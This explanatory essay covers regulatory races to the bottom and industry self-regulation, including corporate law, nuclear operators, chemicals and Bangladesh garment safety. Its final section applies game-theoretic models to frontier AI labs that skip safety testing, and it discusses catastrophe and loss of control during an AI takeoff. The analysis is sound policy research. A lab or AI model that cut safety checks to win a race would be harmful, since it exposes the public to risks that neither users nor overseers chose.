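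The minimum tax survives, but the United States has negotiated an exemption from two of the three rules that enforce it. How well the tax holds will depend on whether havens keep their domestic top-up taxes despite pressure from American multinationals.

### Whether Delaware made company law worse

In 1974, William Cary argued that Delaware had written its corporate law to please managers at the expense of shareholders. Managers choose where a company incorporates, and Delaware earns a large part of its revenue from company fees.

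Ralph Winter, another law professor, replied in 1977 that managers also have to raise money. If Delaware's law let managers enrich themselves, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Raising capital would cost those companies more, and their low share prices would attract takeover bidders who might dismiss the managers. On this view, competition pushes states towards laws that investors like.

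Roberta Romano tested Cary's theory in the 1980s by looking at share prices when companies moved their legal home, usually to Delaware. Prices tended to rise, though the theory implied they should fall. Romano also argued that Delaware was a reliable home because it depended on company fees and had a lot to lose if it let its law deteriorate.

The share-price evidence counts against a simple race to the bottom, but companies often moved when they were planning acquisitions or other changes, and investors may have been responding to those plans. Lucian Bebchuk, a critic of the competition, accepted that it could produce good rules on many subjects but argued that the danger lies in rules that matter a great deal to managers personally, such as defences against takeovers, because managers may accept a somewhat lower share price to keep their jobs.

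The competition has intensified recently. Tesla, SpaceX and Dropbox are among the companies that have left Delaware after several controversial rulings by its business court, according to *Is “DExit” real?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). Texas opened a business court in 2024, and in 2025 it let public companies set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3 per cent, for suing directors on the company's behalf. In a company worth $10 billion, a 3 per cent stake is worth $300 million.

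Bloomberg Law's *Nevada Reincorporation Trend Tied to Amended Code* (2025) reports that Delaware quickly amended its laws after Nevada and Texas changed theirs to attract companies. The amendment made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals between a company and its controlling shareholder. Figures from Foley & Lardner (2026), which run into the first quarter of 2026, show no noticeable slowdown in companies leaving Delaware after the amendment.

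Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* (2026) counts 33 public companies worth at least $250 million that left Delaware between January 2024 and July 2026. That is a small number, since about two-thirds of large American companies have their legal home in the state. The fall in Delaware's share of companies newly listing on the stock market is more worrying for the state. That share fell from over 80 per cent in 2022–24 to just under 62 per cent in 2025, while Nevada took nearly 17 per cent and Texas just under 4, according to *DExit* (2026), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net.

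Delaware's response is good evidence that states compete, and the recent changes mostly favour managers and controlling shareholders, as Cary would have predicted. Supporters say the changes discourage wasteful lawsuits, which would benefit the other shareholders too. It is too early to tell from share prices or companies' conduct which view is right.

### The California effect

Competition can also raise standards. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's limits on car exhaust. California set stricter limits than the rest of the United States, and carmakers met them because the market was too large to abandon. Federal law later let other states adopt California's limits, and several did.

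Carmakers that had already paid for cleaner engines had reason to want the same rule for their competitors, as SC Johnson did with its plastic packaging. Vogel found that German carmakers, which sold many cars in the United States, supported stricter European limits in the 1980s. French and Italian firms, which sold mostly small cars at home, resisted the stricter limits.

Britain similarly used its ports to impose the load line on foreign ships. In each case the regulator controlled access to something companies needed, and inspectors could check the ship or car itself. It is much harder to tell from a finished car how the factory treated its workers or handled its waste. If making two versions is cheap enough, companies may also sell a cleaner one in the strict market and keep selling the old one everywhere else.

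A government with a large market also needs the legal power to set its own rules. California needed federal permission for its car rules, and in 2025 Congress withdrew that permission for some of the newest ones.

### How often governments race downwards

A race occurs only if companies move in response to differences in regulation and governments change their rules to attract or keep them. In *Regulatory Races* (2016), Carruthers and Lamoreaux reviewed research on labour, the environment, company law and banking and found that both conditions hold "only in rare circumstances". More often, local politics leads different places to choose different standards. When standards converge, governments have usually coordinated or copied one another.

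Shipping and company charters come close to meeting both conditions, because an owner can change a registration without moving the business. Moving a factory means leaving behind its buildings, workers and suppliers. Complying with an environmental rule often costs much less than moving, so a government can usually tighten the rule without losing many factories.

Even in company law, states may not go all the way to the bottom. Magnuson's *The Race to the Middle* (2025) argues that they tend to adopt mainstream rules, partly because companies like familiar laws and partly because an extreme law might provoke Congress to step in. The second reason fits Roe's view that the federal government is Delaware's main rival.

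Research on American environmental policy has found competition between states but no steady decline in standards. In 2007, David Konisky studied how strictly states enforced federal pollution laws. He found that states followed their economic competitors both in tightening enforcement and in relaxing it.

These states were also subject to federal minimum standards, which limit how far any state can lower its own. Swire, a law professor, argues that competition among states would probably cause serious failures if Congress repealed the federal standards. The studies cannot rule this out, because they cover only states that were subject to those standards.

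The evidence of a race is stronger for labour standards. Ronald Davies and Krishna Chaitanya Vadlamannati (2013) examined 135 countries from 1985 to 2002 and found that when standards fell in competing countries, a country's own standards tended to fall too. The link was stronger for enforcement than for laws, and strongest among countries whose standards were already weak. A government can send out fewer factory inspectors without repealing any laws, and foreign customers may not notice.

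## Industries that police themselves in nuclear power, chemicals and clothing

Some industries write and police their own standards, which is known as self-regulation. It goes further than a single company's pledge, such as the chicken producers' promises about antibiotics, because rivals make the same commitment and can put pressure on one another. But a company can still join for its reputation and then do less than it promised. American nuclear operators, American chemical manufacturers and international clothing brands each set up a scheme after a disaster, with very different results.

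### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A panel appointed by President Jimmy Carter recommended a new safety body for the industry, according to Claims Journal (2010). By the end of the year, nuclear plant operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they also fund.

The operators had good reason to worry about one another, because another serious accident anywhere might have turned the public against nuclear power and closed every plant in the country. A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, also requires all operators to contribute if the damage from one plant's accident exceeds that plant's own insurance. The blogger Jack Devanney, a harsh critic of government nuclear regulation, argues that this made the plants one another's insurers.

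Suppose there are 20 operators, and one of them can save $5 million a year by cutting maintenance. The cut adds one in a thousand to the yearly chance of an accident that would cost each operator $1 billion. The careless operator's expected loss is $1 million a year, so it still gains $4 million. The other 19 together expect to lose $19 million. They therefore have a strong reason to pay for inspections, because the shared risk is not enough to make the operator careful.

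In this example the careless operator saves money but takes no business from the others. This is fairly realistic, because most American utilities sold power in their own regions and had little direct competition. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, says the industry was unusual in this respect, and also in having nearly identical technology and no trade secrets. INPO therefore had an easier task than a scheme whose members compete for the same customers.

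INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities. The team watches the work, interviews people and grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO does not publish the grades. But once a year, in a closed session, it shows the industry's chief executives a ranking of plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The insurer that the utilities jointly own also uses the grades to set premiums, so a bad grade is expensive as well as embarrassing. Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

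The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can fine operators and close plants. INPO and the NRC still work together, and jointly prepared *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety.

### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, resisted INPO's pressure for years. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found that the plant's performance was declining and told the company's senior managers. A year later INPO gave the plant the lowest grade, and INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". Senior NRC officials also complained. In late 1986 INPO raised the plant's grade slightly, to 4.

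On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. The NRC had heard about this from General Electric engineers, whom Philadelphia Electric had hired to make the control room more professional. The engineers had told management first, but nothing had changed. In Philadelphia Electric's own interviews, witnesses described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everybody there was asleep. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) also blames corporate managers for failing to identify and correct the problem.

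INPO inspected again that September and rated the plant 5 again. On 11 January 1988 Pate wrote to a committee of the company's board. He called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", but placed overall responsibility on headquarters. He wrote that the company had removed operators and managers at the plant, but that apparently nobody in the corporate organisation had been held accountable. Pate asked the company to send copies to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. The insurer already required the company to share INPO's reports as a condition of cover.

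The company's president, John Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January, with a note accepting full responsibility on behalf of senior management. Austin resigned five days later, after the criticism became public, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). By September the company also had a different chief executive, according to a letter from the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (1988). The NRC (1988) imposed what was then its largest fine on a utility.

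INPO had identified the problem more than two years before the shutdown, but its private warnings and low grades did not solve it. By the time Pate's letter helped force out the company's leaders, the regulator had kept the plant closed for ten months. INPO's pressure probably mattered, since Pate told the board plainly that the company's leaders were at fault, but it might have achieved much less if the plant had still been running.

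### Why the performance figures prove little

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the operators' dependence on one another's safety. American reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 per cent in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2000. Emergency shutdowns also became much rarer.

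These figures suggest better maintenance and fewer breakdowns, but they do not measure the risk of a disaster, because serious accidents are too rare to show a trend. More than two-thirds of the increase in output came after 1990, when INPO was already a decade old. By then many states were opening their electricity markets to competition, which gave owners more reason to keep plants running. The NRC had also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island.

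Researchers would usually separate these causes by comparing INPO's members with similar plants that did not join, but nearly every operator joined at about the same time, leaving no such group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note this difficulty for schemes in concentrated industries generally in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* INPO may well have made nuclear power much safer, but the evidence comes from cases such as Peach Bottom and from people who know the industry rather than from a controlled comparison.

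### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Another leak followed at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Polls also found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little by itself to restore its reputation. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have adopted environmental codes only in industries that the public already distrusts.

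At the end of the 1980s the main American chemical trade association launched Responsible Care and required all its members, about 180 companies, to follow six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what procedures companies should have but not how much pollution they should cut. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could in principle have met the requirement for "ongoing reduction" by using less paper in its offices.

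Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

A scheme with no checks is prone to adverse selection, in which the worst performers have the most reason to join. Suppose four companies emit 10, 20, 30 and 40 tonnes of a pollutant, and outsiders judge every member by the members' average. If all four join, the average is 25, which makes the dirtiest company look much better than it is and the cleanest look much worse. If the cleanest leaves and publishes its own figures, the average among the rest rises to 30, and the company that emits 20 tonnes has more reason to leave too. The dirtiest company always gains by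 staying. An inspector who kept it out or made it clean up would remove the problem.

King and Lenox looked for signs of this in the emissions that American factories report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each factory's emissions with what they would expect from its size and type of production. The companies in Responsible Care were dirtier, larger and better known than others in the same line of business.

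That is consistent with adverse selection but does not prove it. Companies already in the trade association had to adopt Responsible Care to stay, so many of the dirty ones may have joined years earlier for other reasons. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join after the program launched or that clean ones left.

Their more damaging finding is that members did not improve any faster than other companies during the study period, when toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half. Members improved more slowly in some estimates, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. The safest reading is therefore that membership did not help.

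The companies that joined may have been the ones that would have found it hardest to cut pollution anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this with data on other factories owned by the same company. If local pressure forces a company to clean up a factory in New Jersey, for example, the company can join Responsible Care at less extra cost, and its factory in Louisiana becomes a member too. The New Jersey pressure should not otherwise affect pollution in Louisiana, so the researchers could use it to estimate the effect of membership on the Louisiana factory, provided that cleaner methods do not spread from one factory to the other.

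Their working paper covered 2,735 factories from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership did not reduce pollution relative to a factory's size. In several estimates, it raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7 to 9 per cent. In 2013, using a slightly larger sample, they estimated that membership raised a factory's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9 per cent. It is hard to see why joining would make a factory dirtier, unless membership protected it from criticism or inspections. But two research teams using different methods failed to find the benefit the scheme promised.

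The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), found a better result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* estimates that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 factories each year, a reduction of 69 per cent. A second method, matching members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100. Both methods found fewer accidents among members, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. An explosion damages the company's own factory and may kill its workers, while the harm from routine emissions falls mostly on the neighbours. Companies may therefore have taken the safety codes more seriously because they had more to gain from them.

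### What outside certification changed

The association announced in 2002 that members would need certification by independent auditors. The new system started in 2005, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007. According to a federal report cited in Andrew King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), research by King and Lenox played a direct role in the reform.

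The auditors check that a company has a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but they do not set a limit on emissions. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) compared members' factories with other chemical factories before and after the change. Emissions were falling in both groups, and certification did not make them fall noticeably faster among members. The final version (2019) reached the same conclusion.

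Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used data from 1,136 factories and found that certification had no significant effect on accidents either. Some members may already have had good safety systems, leaving auditors little to improve. The law also covered about three-quarters of Responsible Care's original requirements by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988. Even so, outside inspection seems to achieve little if a company can pass it without reducing the harm.

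### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh that housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed at least 1,138 people. The factories supplied well-known foreign brands, which did not own them and relied on private audits that failed to prevent the disaster.

A factory owner who paid for fire doors or stronger columns had to charge more than a competitor who did not, and foreign buyers could easily switch. Most factories supply several brands, so if one brand paid for repairs, its rivals would get safer suppliers for nothing. If it instead threatened to stop buying from an unsafe factory, the factory could turn to other customers.

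Within weeks of the collapse, a group of brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international trade unions. Ashwin, Kabeer and Schüßler (2020) describe it as a legally binding five-year agreement that eventually had more than 220 signatories. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published their findings. Brands had to help make repairs affordable, and all of them had to stop buying from any factory that refused repairs.

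The unions could take a brand to arbitration and ask a court to enforce the result. In 2016 they brought cases against two brands over slow repairs. Both brands settled, and one paid $2.3 million, most of it for work at its suppliers' factories. Responsible Care gave no outside body similar power over chemical companies.

Most large American retailers objected to these terms. Common Dreams (2013), a news site sympathetic to the unions, reported that only two had signed by that autumn. Walmart, Gap and others formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. The Alliance also inspected factories and cut off some that failed to make repairs, but unions were not parties to it and could not take its members to arbitration.

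By late 2018, both schemes reported that factories had repaired about 90% of the faults inspectors had found. The Alliance's result suggests that inspections and the threat of lost orders may matter more than arbitration. But many factories supplied members of both groups, so the Alliance probably benefited from the Accord's stricter terms. The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, while the Accord continued.

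Although nine-tenths of the faults have been repaired, the rest are spread across many factories. In April 2026, 13 years after the collapse, hundreds of factories in the programme still had hazards to repair, according to the International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* (2026). The programme also covers only part of the industry. In 2025, a fire killed at least 16 people at a garment factory and chemical warehouse in Dhaka where the exits were locked. As far as the International Accord knew, neither supplied its signatories.

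### Effects on wages and jobs

In 2013, critics including the economist Benjamin Powell had warned that Bangladesh could not afford rich countries' safety standards. Powell later helped to test the claim. Grier, Mahmood and Powell (2023), in *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff*, compared Bangladesh with a weighted mix of cases chosen to match its garment industry before the disaster. They estimate that Bangladesh had 33 per cent fewer garment factories by 2016, and 28 per cent fewer garment workers by 2017, than it would otherwise have had.

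The estimates depend heavily on how well the comparison cases match Bangladesh. They also include the effects of everything else that followed the disaster, such as bad publicity and a large rise in the minimum wage at the end of 2013, so they do not show how many jobs were lost because of the Accord. But safer buildings cost money, and some factories probably closed or moved their orders elsewhere as a result.

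*The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2023) examines the workers who stayed. It uses labour surveys from 2003 to 2016 to compare garment workers with people in other Bangladeshi industries, as the economists explain on VoxEU. Working conditions improved, and women's wages rose at first. But by 2016 women's wages had fallen by 20 per cent, according to a summary of the study on Evidensia, and there were signs that fewer workers had written contracts. Employers seem to have recovered some of the cost of better conditions by paying less to women who earned more than the minimum wage.

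This study also measures all the reforms together. If its explanation is right, workers paid for part of their own safety. The Accord asked brands to help make repairs affordable, but it did not stop them from bargaining for low prices.

### The Accord in 2026

In June 2020 a new body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over inspections in Bangladesh. Owners of the inspected factories sit on its board alongside brands and unions, so they have more influence than they had under the original Accord. Brands and unions have since agreed a wider International Accord and extended it to Pakistan. IndustriALL, one of the two unions, says inspectors had visited 351 factories there by March 2026. It also says that earlier negotiations were difficult and that some brands left.

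The International Accord (2026) announced in September that 300 brands had signed, more than ever before. They buy from over 2,000 factories with 3.4 million workers in the two countries. The Bangladesh agreement expires on 31 December 2026, and in April the brands and unions were preparing to negotiate its renewal. Unlike an ordinary law, which stays in force until a government repeals it, an agreement that ends every few years gives brands regular chances to leave or to ask for weaker terms.

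### What the schemes had in common

Writing for Tuck, King concludes that successful self-regulation usually needs impartial checks on members, a way to revise the rules, and either pressure from campaigners or the threat of government action. The table compares the three schemes.

| | Nuclear operators' institute | Responsible Care | Bangladesh Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | One accident could close every plant, and operators share the damages | One company's accident hurts the whole industry's reputation | A disaster hurts the brands that buy from the factory, and to some extent the others |
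| Inspection | Teams that include staff from other plants | Self-assessment at first, then outside audits of management systems | Independent engineers who examine buildings |
| Sanctions | Low grades, higher premiums and possible action by the regulator | Expulsion, which the association never used in the period studied | Lost orders for factories and arbitration for brands |
| Publicity | Confidential grades, seen by chief executives and the insurer | Self-assessments sent to the association, with emissions in a government database | Published reports on each factory |

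Competitors whose fortunes depend on one another have a reason to start a scheme, but individual members may still not do their part. The chemical companies shared a reputation, and each could benefit from it while others did the work. King and Lenox point out that a fishing community suffers directly when it overfishes, whereas a chemical association can protect its members by improving the public's view of pollution without reducing the pollution itself.

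INPO and the Accord both sent inspectors to check hazards on site, in control rooms or in factories with cracked columns. Their members could also face sanctions when inspectors found a problem. Responsible Care at first had neither inspections nor sanctions, and the audits it later added did not measure pollution. On this evidence, inspection and sanctions matter more than the wording of a code.

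The role of publicity is less straightforward. Confidentiality probably makes operators more willing to admit mistakes to INPO, and the people with most power over a utility can see its grade anyway. At Peach Bottom, however, private pressure was not enough for years, and the utility's president resigned only after the criticism became public. Clothing brands have no common regulator or insurer to read a private report, so the Accord depends more on publication.

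The nuclear scheme has attracted the most imitators. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body should supplement strong federal regulation. Oil companies compete directly and guard their technology, so they have less reason than nuclear operators to open their sites to competitors.

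### When cooperation becomes collusion

Rivals who meet to discuss standards can also discuss prices. In 2011 the European Commission fined Procter & Gamble and Unilever €315 million for fixing the price of washing powder with a third manufacturer, Henkel. The cartel grew out of meetings about an industry programme to make detergents better for the environment. The companies had agreed to reduce packaging and the size of each dose, and also agreed not to pass the savings on to customers.

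Companies can also use agreements to keep standards low. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. All three had the technology to do better. They had met for years to discuss technical matters, and much of that discussion was legitimate.

A scheme may also keep newcomers out. If insurance depends on membership, as Devanney says it does in nuclear power, the members control who can enter the industry. Bossavie and colleagues report that buyers became more reluctant to let their suppliers in Bangladesh subcontract to smaller factories. Some of those factories were probably dangerous, but a safe small factory may also struggle to pay for inspections and paperwork, which gives established competitors good reason to support requiring them.

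The Accord reduces these risks by including unions, which gain from higher clothing prices only if some of the money reaches workers. Its published reports also let outsiders see why a factory lost its orders. Neither safeguard is complete, since unions and large factories may both be content to see small factories go out of business.

Competition law can also weaken self-regulation, because it often restricts the penalties that competitors may impose on one another. King and Lenox give this as part of the reason the chemical association had so little control over its members. A government can avoid this problem by keeping the power to punish. INPO can tell the NRC what its inspectors have found, and the NRC can then decide whether to fine the operator or close the plant.

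## Whether AI development has the structure of a race to the bottom

A frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models, can save time by cutting safety tests short. If its rivals do the same, none gains much of a lead and the public gets riskier models. Whether labs face this pressure is harder to establish than it was for halibut boats, because the industry is young and much of the work happens in private.

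In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) presented AI partly as a way out of such races, hoping that a powerful system with human values could one day end them. The forum post *TED talk on Moloch and AI* discusses a talk in which Liv Boeree applied the essay's argument to competition between AI companies.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early formal model, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. More teams, and more hostility between them, can raise the risk of disaster. Better information about one another's progress can also raise it, because a team that sees a close rival has more reason to skip precautions.

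### The four questions applied to AI

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives several reasons why an early release might benefit a company. Users' questions and corrections help it improve its next model, better models can speed up its own research, and customers who have built their work around its AI find it hard to leave. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) points out, however, that labs overtake one another every few weeks and that many users choose whatever is cheap and convenient. There is no good estimate of how much business a lab loses by delaying a release for safety tests, so the competitive gain, $b$ in the ten-firm model, is unknown.

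Who suffers depends on the kind of harm. An unreliable model annoys the customers who pay for it, so labs have a commercial reason to fix it. A model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers harms people who never chose to use it, and the lab pays damages only if a court holds it liable. If people lost control of a very capable system, the labs might suffer along with everyone else, but each lab would bear only a small part of the harm.

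Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but they know much less about the models that labs use only internally, or about how much effort labs put into making their models safe. In this respect, AI safety work is closer to Schelling's example of a tow chain in the boot, which other drivers can't see, than to his example of snow tyres, which they can.

A national law does not bind foreign labs directly, and nobody can take back an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Techniques also cross borders. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's complaint that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models so they could train their own models on the answers.

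### Releasing too early or waiting too long

Choi and colleagues model two firms, each with an AI product that may be unsafe. In the first of two periods, a firm can either release its product, which reveals whether it is safe, or test it privately. If a released product is unsafe, it causes a catastrophe, and the firm withdraws the product and pays for part of the harm.

Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that both products are unsafe, and otherwise both are safe. The market is worth £100 million per period if the products are safe, and an unsafe release costs £500 million in damages. Firms that release at the same time split the profit or the damages equally. Testing always reveals whether a product is safe. A firm that releases alone in the first period keeps 80 per cent of the market in the second. The table shows one firm's expected profit over both periods.

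| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | £40m | £16m |
| Firm releases early | £44m | £30m |

A firm that releases early while its rival waits expects to lose £20 million in the first period and earn £64 million in the second. The total, £44 million, is slightly more than the £40 million it would expect if both waited. Releasing early is also better if the rival does so. Both firms therefore release early and expect only £30 million each. They also expose the public to a one-in-five chance of a catastrophe that testing would have prevented.

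Poor testing can produce the opposite problem. Suppose tests reveal nothing, damages are £700 million, and the first firm to release keeps only 60 per cent of the market. If the two firms released together, they would expect to make £20 million between them. But neither releases, because a firm that releases first expects to lose £12 million while its rival learns from the result for free.

This is more waiting than is good for the firms, but it may be good for the public. Choi and colleagues find that when a catastrophe would greatly harm society, the best outcome is that neither firm releases in the first period, unless the second period matters sufficiently more than the first.

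A premature release becomes more likely when the first firm to release keeps more of the market. It also becomes more likely when the two products are more alike, because a firm with a safe product can then expect its rival's product to be safe too. In some cases each firm releases early only because it expects the other to, and both would wait if they trusted each other to wait. The model assumes that firms can withdraw an unsafe product without further harm. A company can do that with a chatbot on its own servers, but not with an open-weight model.

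### When two firms can hold back

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. In their model, safety research advances at a steady speed $g$, while each firm can develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits rise by $\alpha$ for each unit of its own progress and fall by $\beta$ for each unit of its rival's.

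Suppose $\alpha = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.4$ and $g = 0.5$, with time in years. Profits grow at 20 per cent a year if both firms race and at 10 per cent if both keep level with safety. Racing together therefore adds $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, or 10 percentage points of growth. A firm that slows down alone loses $(1-g)\alpha$, or 30 points, because its rival's progress still hurts it.

These two figures are also the thresholds for the risk of disaster, if that risk is the same no matter how far AI gets ahead of safety.

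| Yearly rate of disaster while AI is ahead of safety | What the firms do, starting level with safety |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Both race |
| 10% to 30% | Both race or both hold back, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 30% | Holding back is stable, and racing by both is not |

In the middle range, each firm does best by doing what the other does, as with countries deciding whether to join the ozone treaty. If safety research moved faster, at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the thresholds would fall to 4 and 12 per cent, because the firms would give up less by keeping pace with it.

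Below the lower threshold, the firms race even though each can see exactly what the other is doing. Most people would find a 5 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe intolerable, but the firms in this model count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would hold back more readily if they also counted losses to society.

They then add a delay between developing a model and releasing it, during which the rival cannot see it, so a firm can build a lead in secret. Suppose the firms discount future profits at 25 per cent a year. With the original figures and a disaster rate of 20 per cent, the firms can still hold back, by their formula, if the delay is no longer than about three and a half years. At a disaster rate of 12 per cent, the limit is about eight months.

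Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman find that information makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it helps firms hold back. The results differ because teams in Armstrong's model choose their precautions once, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond when a rival speeds up. If a single breakthrough would settle the contest, firms might have no time to respond, and Armstrong's model would be the better guide.

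In Fudenberg and Koh's account, hidden models earn no money and endanger no one until they are released. Real labs use unreleased models in their own research, so a secret lead can grow faster than it does in their account, and an accident can happen before the public knows the system exists.

### How much of the speed comes from the prize

A lab may develop AI faster than the labs would collectively choose, both because it wants to win business from its rivals and because it bears only part of the risk that its speed creates. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much each reason matters.

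Gan models three labs during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating that rival to a commercial prize by about 2.5. A catastrophe wipes out every lab's stake. The model starts with a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, both taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

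| | Length of takeoff | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 months | 50% | 75% |
| No advantage in arriving first, but each lab still counts only its share of the risk | 55 months | 0.33% | 12% |
| All labs follow the pace that maximises their joint payoff | 69 months | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the prize for speed first closes 63 percentage points of the 69-point gap in the chance of catastrophe between racing and the joint pace. If the labs are instead first made to count all the risk they create, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33 per cent, and removing the prize then closes only 39 per cent of the original gap. Averaged over the two orders, the prize accounts for about 65 per cent of the gap. That average falls to 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75.

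These percentages come from a model, not from measurements of real companies. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the prize motive to produce that result. The calculation therefore shows how strong the motive would need to be to explain such a speed. If a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of motive makes labs spend half. The joint pace is hard to take literally, since the labs would do almost no capability research for nearly six years. The model leaves out what customers would pay for better AI in the meantime and how they would benefit from it.

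Gan's model is more useful for judging what one careful lab can achieve. If one of the three labs slows to the joint pace, the other two cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That is about a quarter of the reduction achieved when all three slow down. A lab could fairly say that acting alone achieves much less than a common rule would, but not that it achieves nothing.

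Better safety research also reduces the risk less than it would if labs didn't respond by speeding up. If safety research became a quarter more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63 per cent at the labs' old speed, but it would be 66 per cent at the faster speed they would choose.

### An experiment with rival players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyses the choices of 338 online volunteers who played rival technology companies in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Players earned 1 unit each if both chose safe development and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.

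The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Whoever had taken more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. A winner could then lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

In a nine-round game in the 60 per cent group, two players who always chose safe would earn 59 units each, while two who always chose unsafe would expect 27 each. But a player who chose unsafe once against an always-safe opponent would win the whole prize and expect about 103. Players therefore had a very strong incentive to take a small risk, even though both would do badly if they kept taking it.

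From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group and 56 per cent of the time in each of the others. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

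The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis, and it is weak. In one version, after a round in which both players had chosen safe, those who were further behind were more likely to choose unsafe (p = 0.048, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05). In another version, the link was not statistically significant. Unsafe choices were more clearly linked to the opponent's behaviour. In the simpler versions of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the opponent had just made one, although the method planned in advance gave a weaker result.

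Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without competition. The setback hurt only the winner who had taken the risk, whereas an AI accident could hurt many others. The directors of a large company may also behave differently from someone playing for £2.

### What companies have done

Some of the labs' conduct is what these models would predict. In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops Claude, dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its AI systems' abilities.

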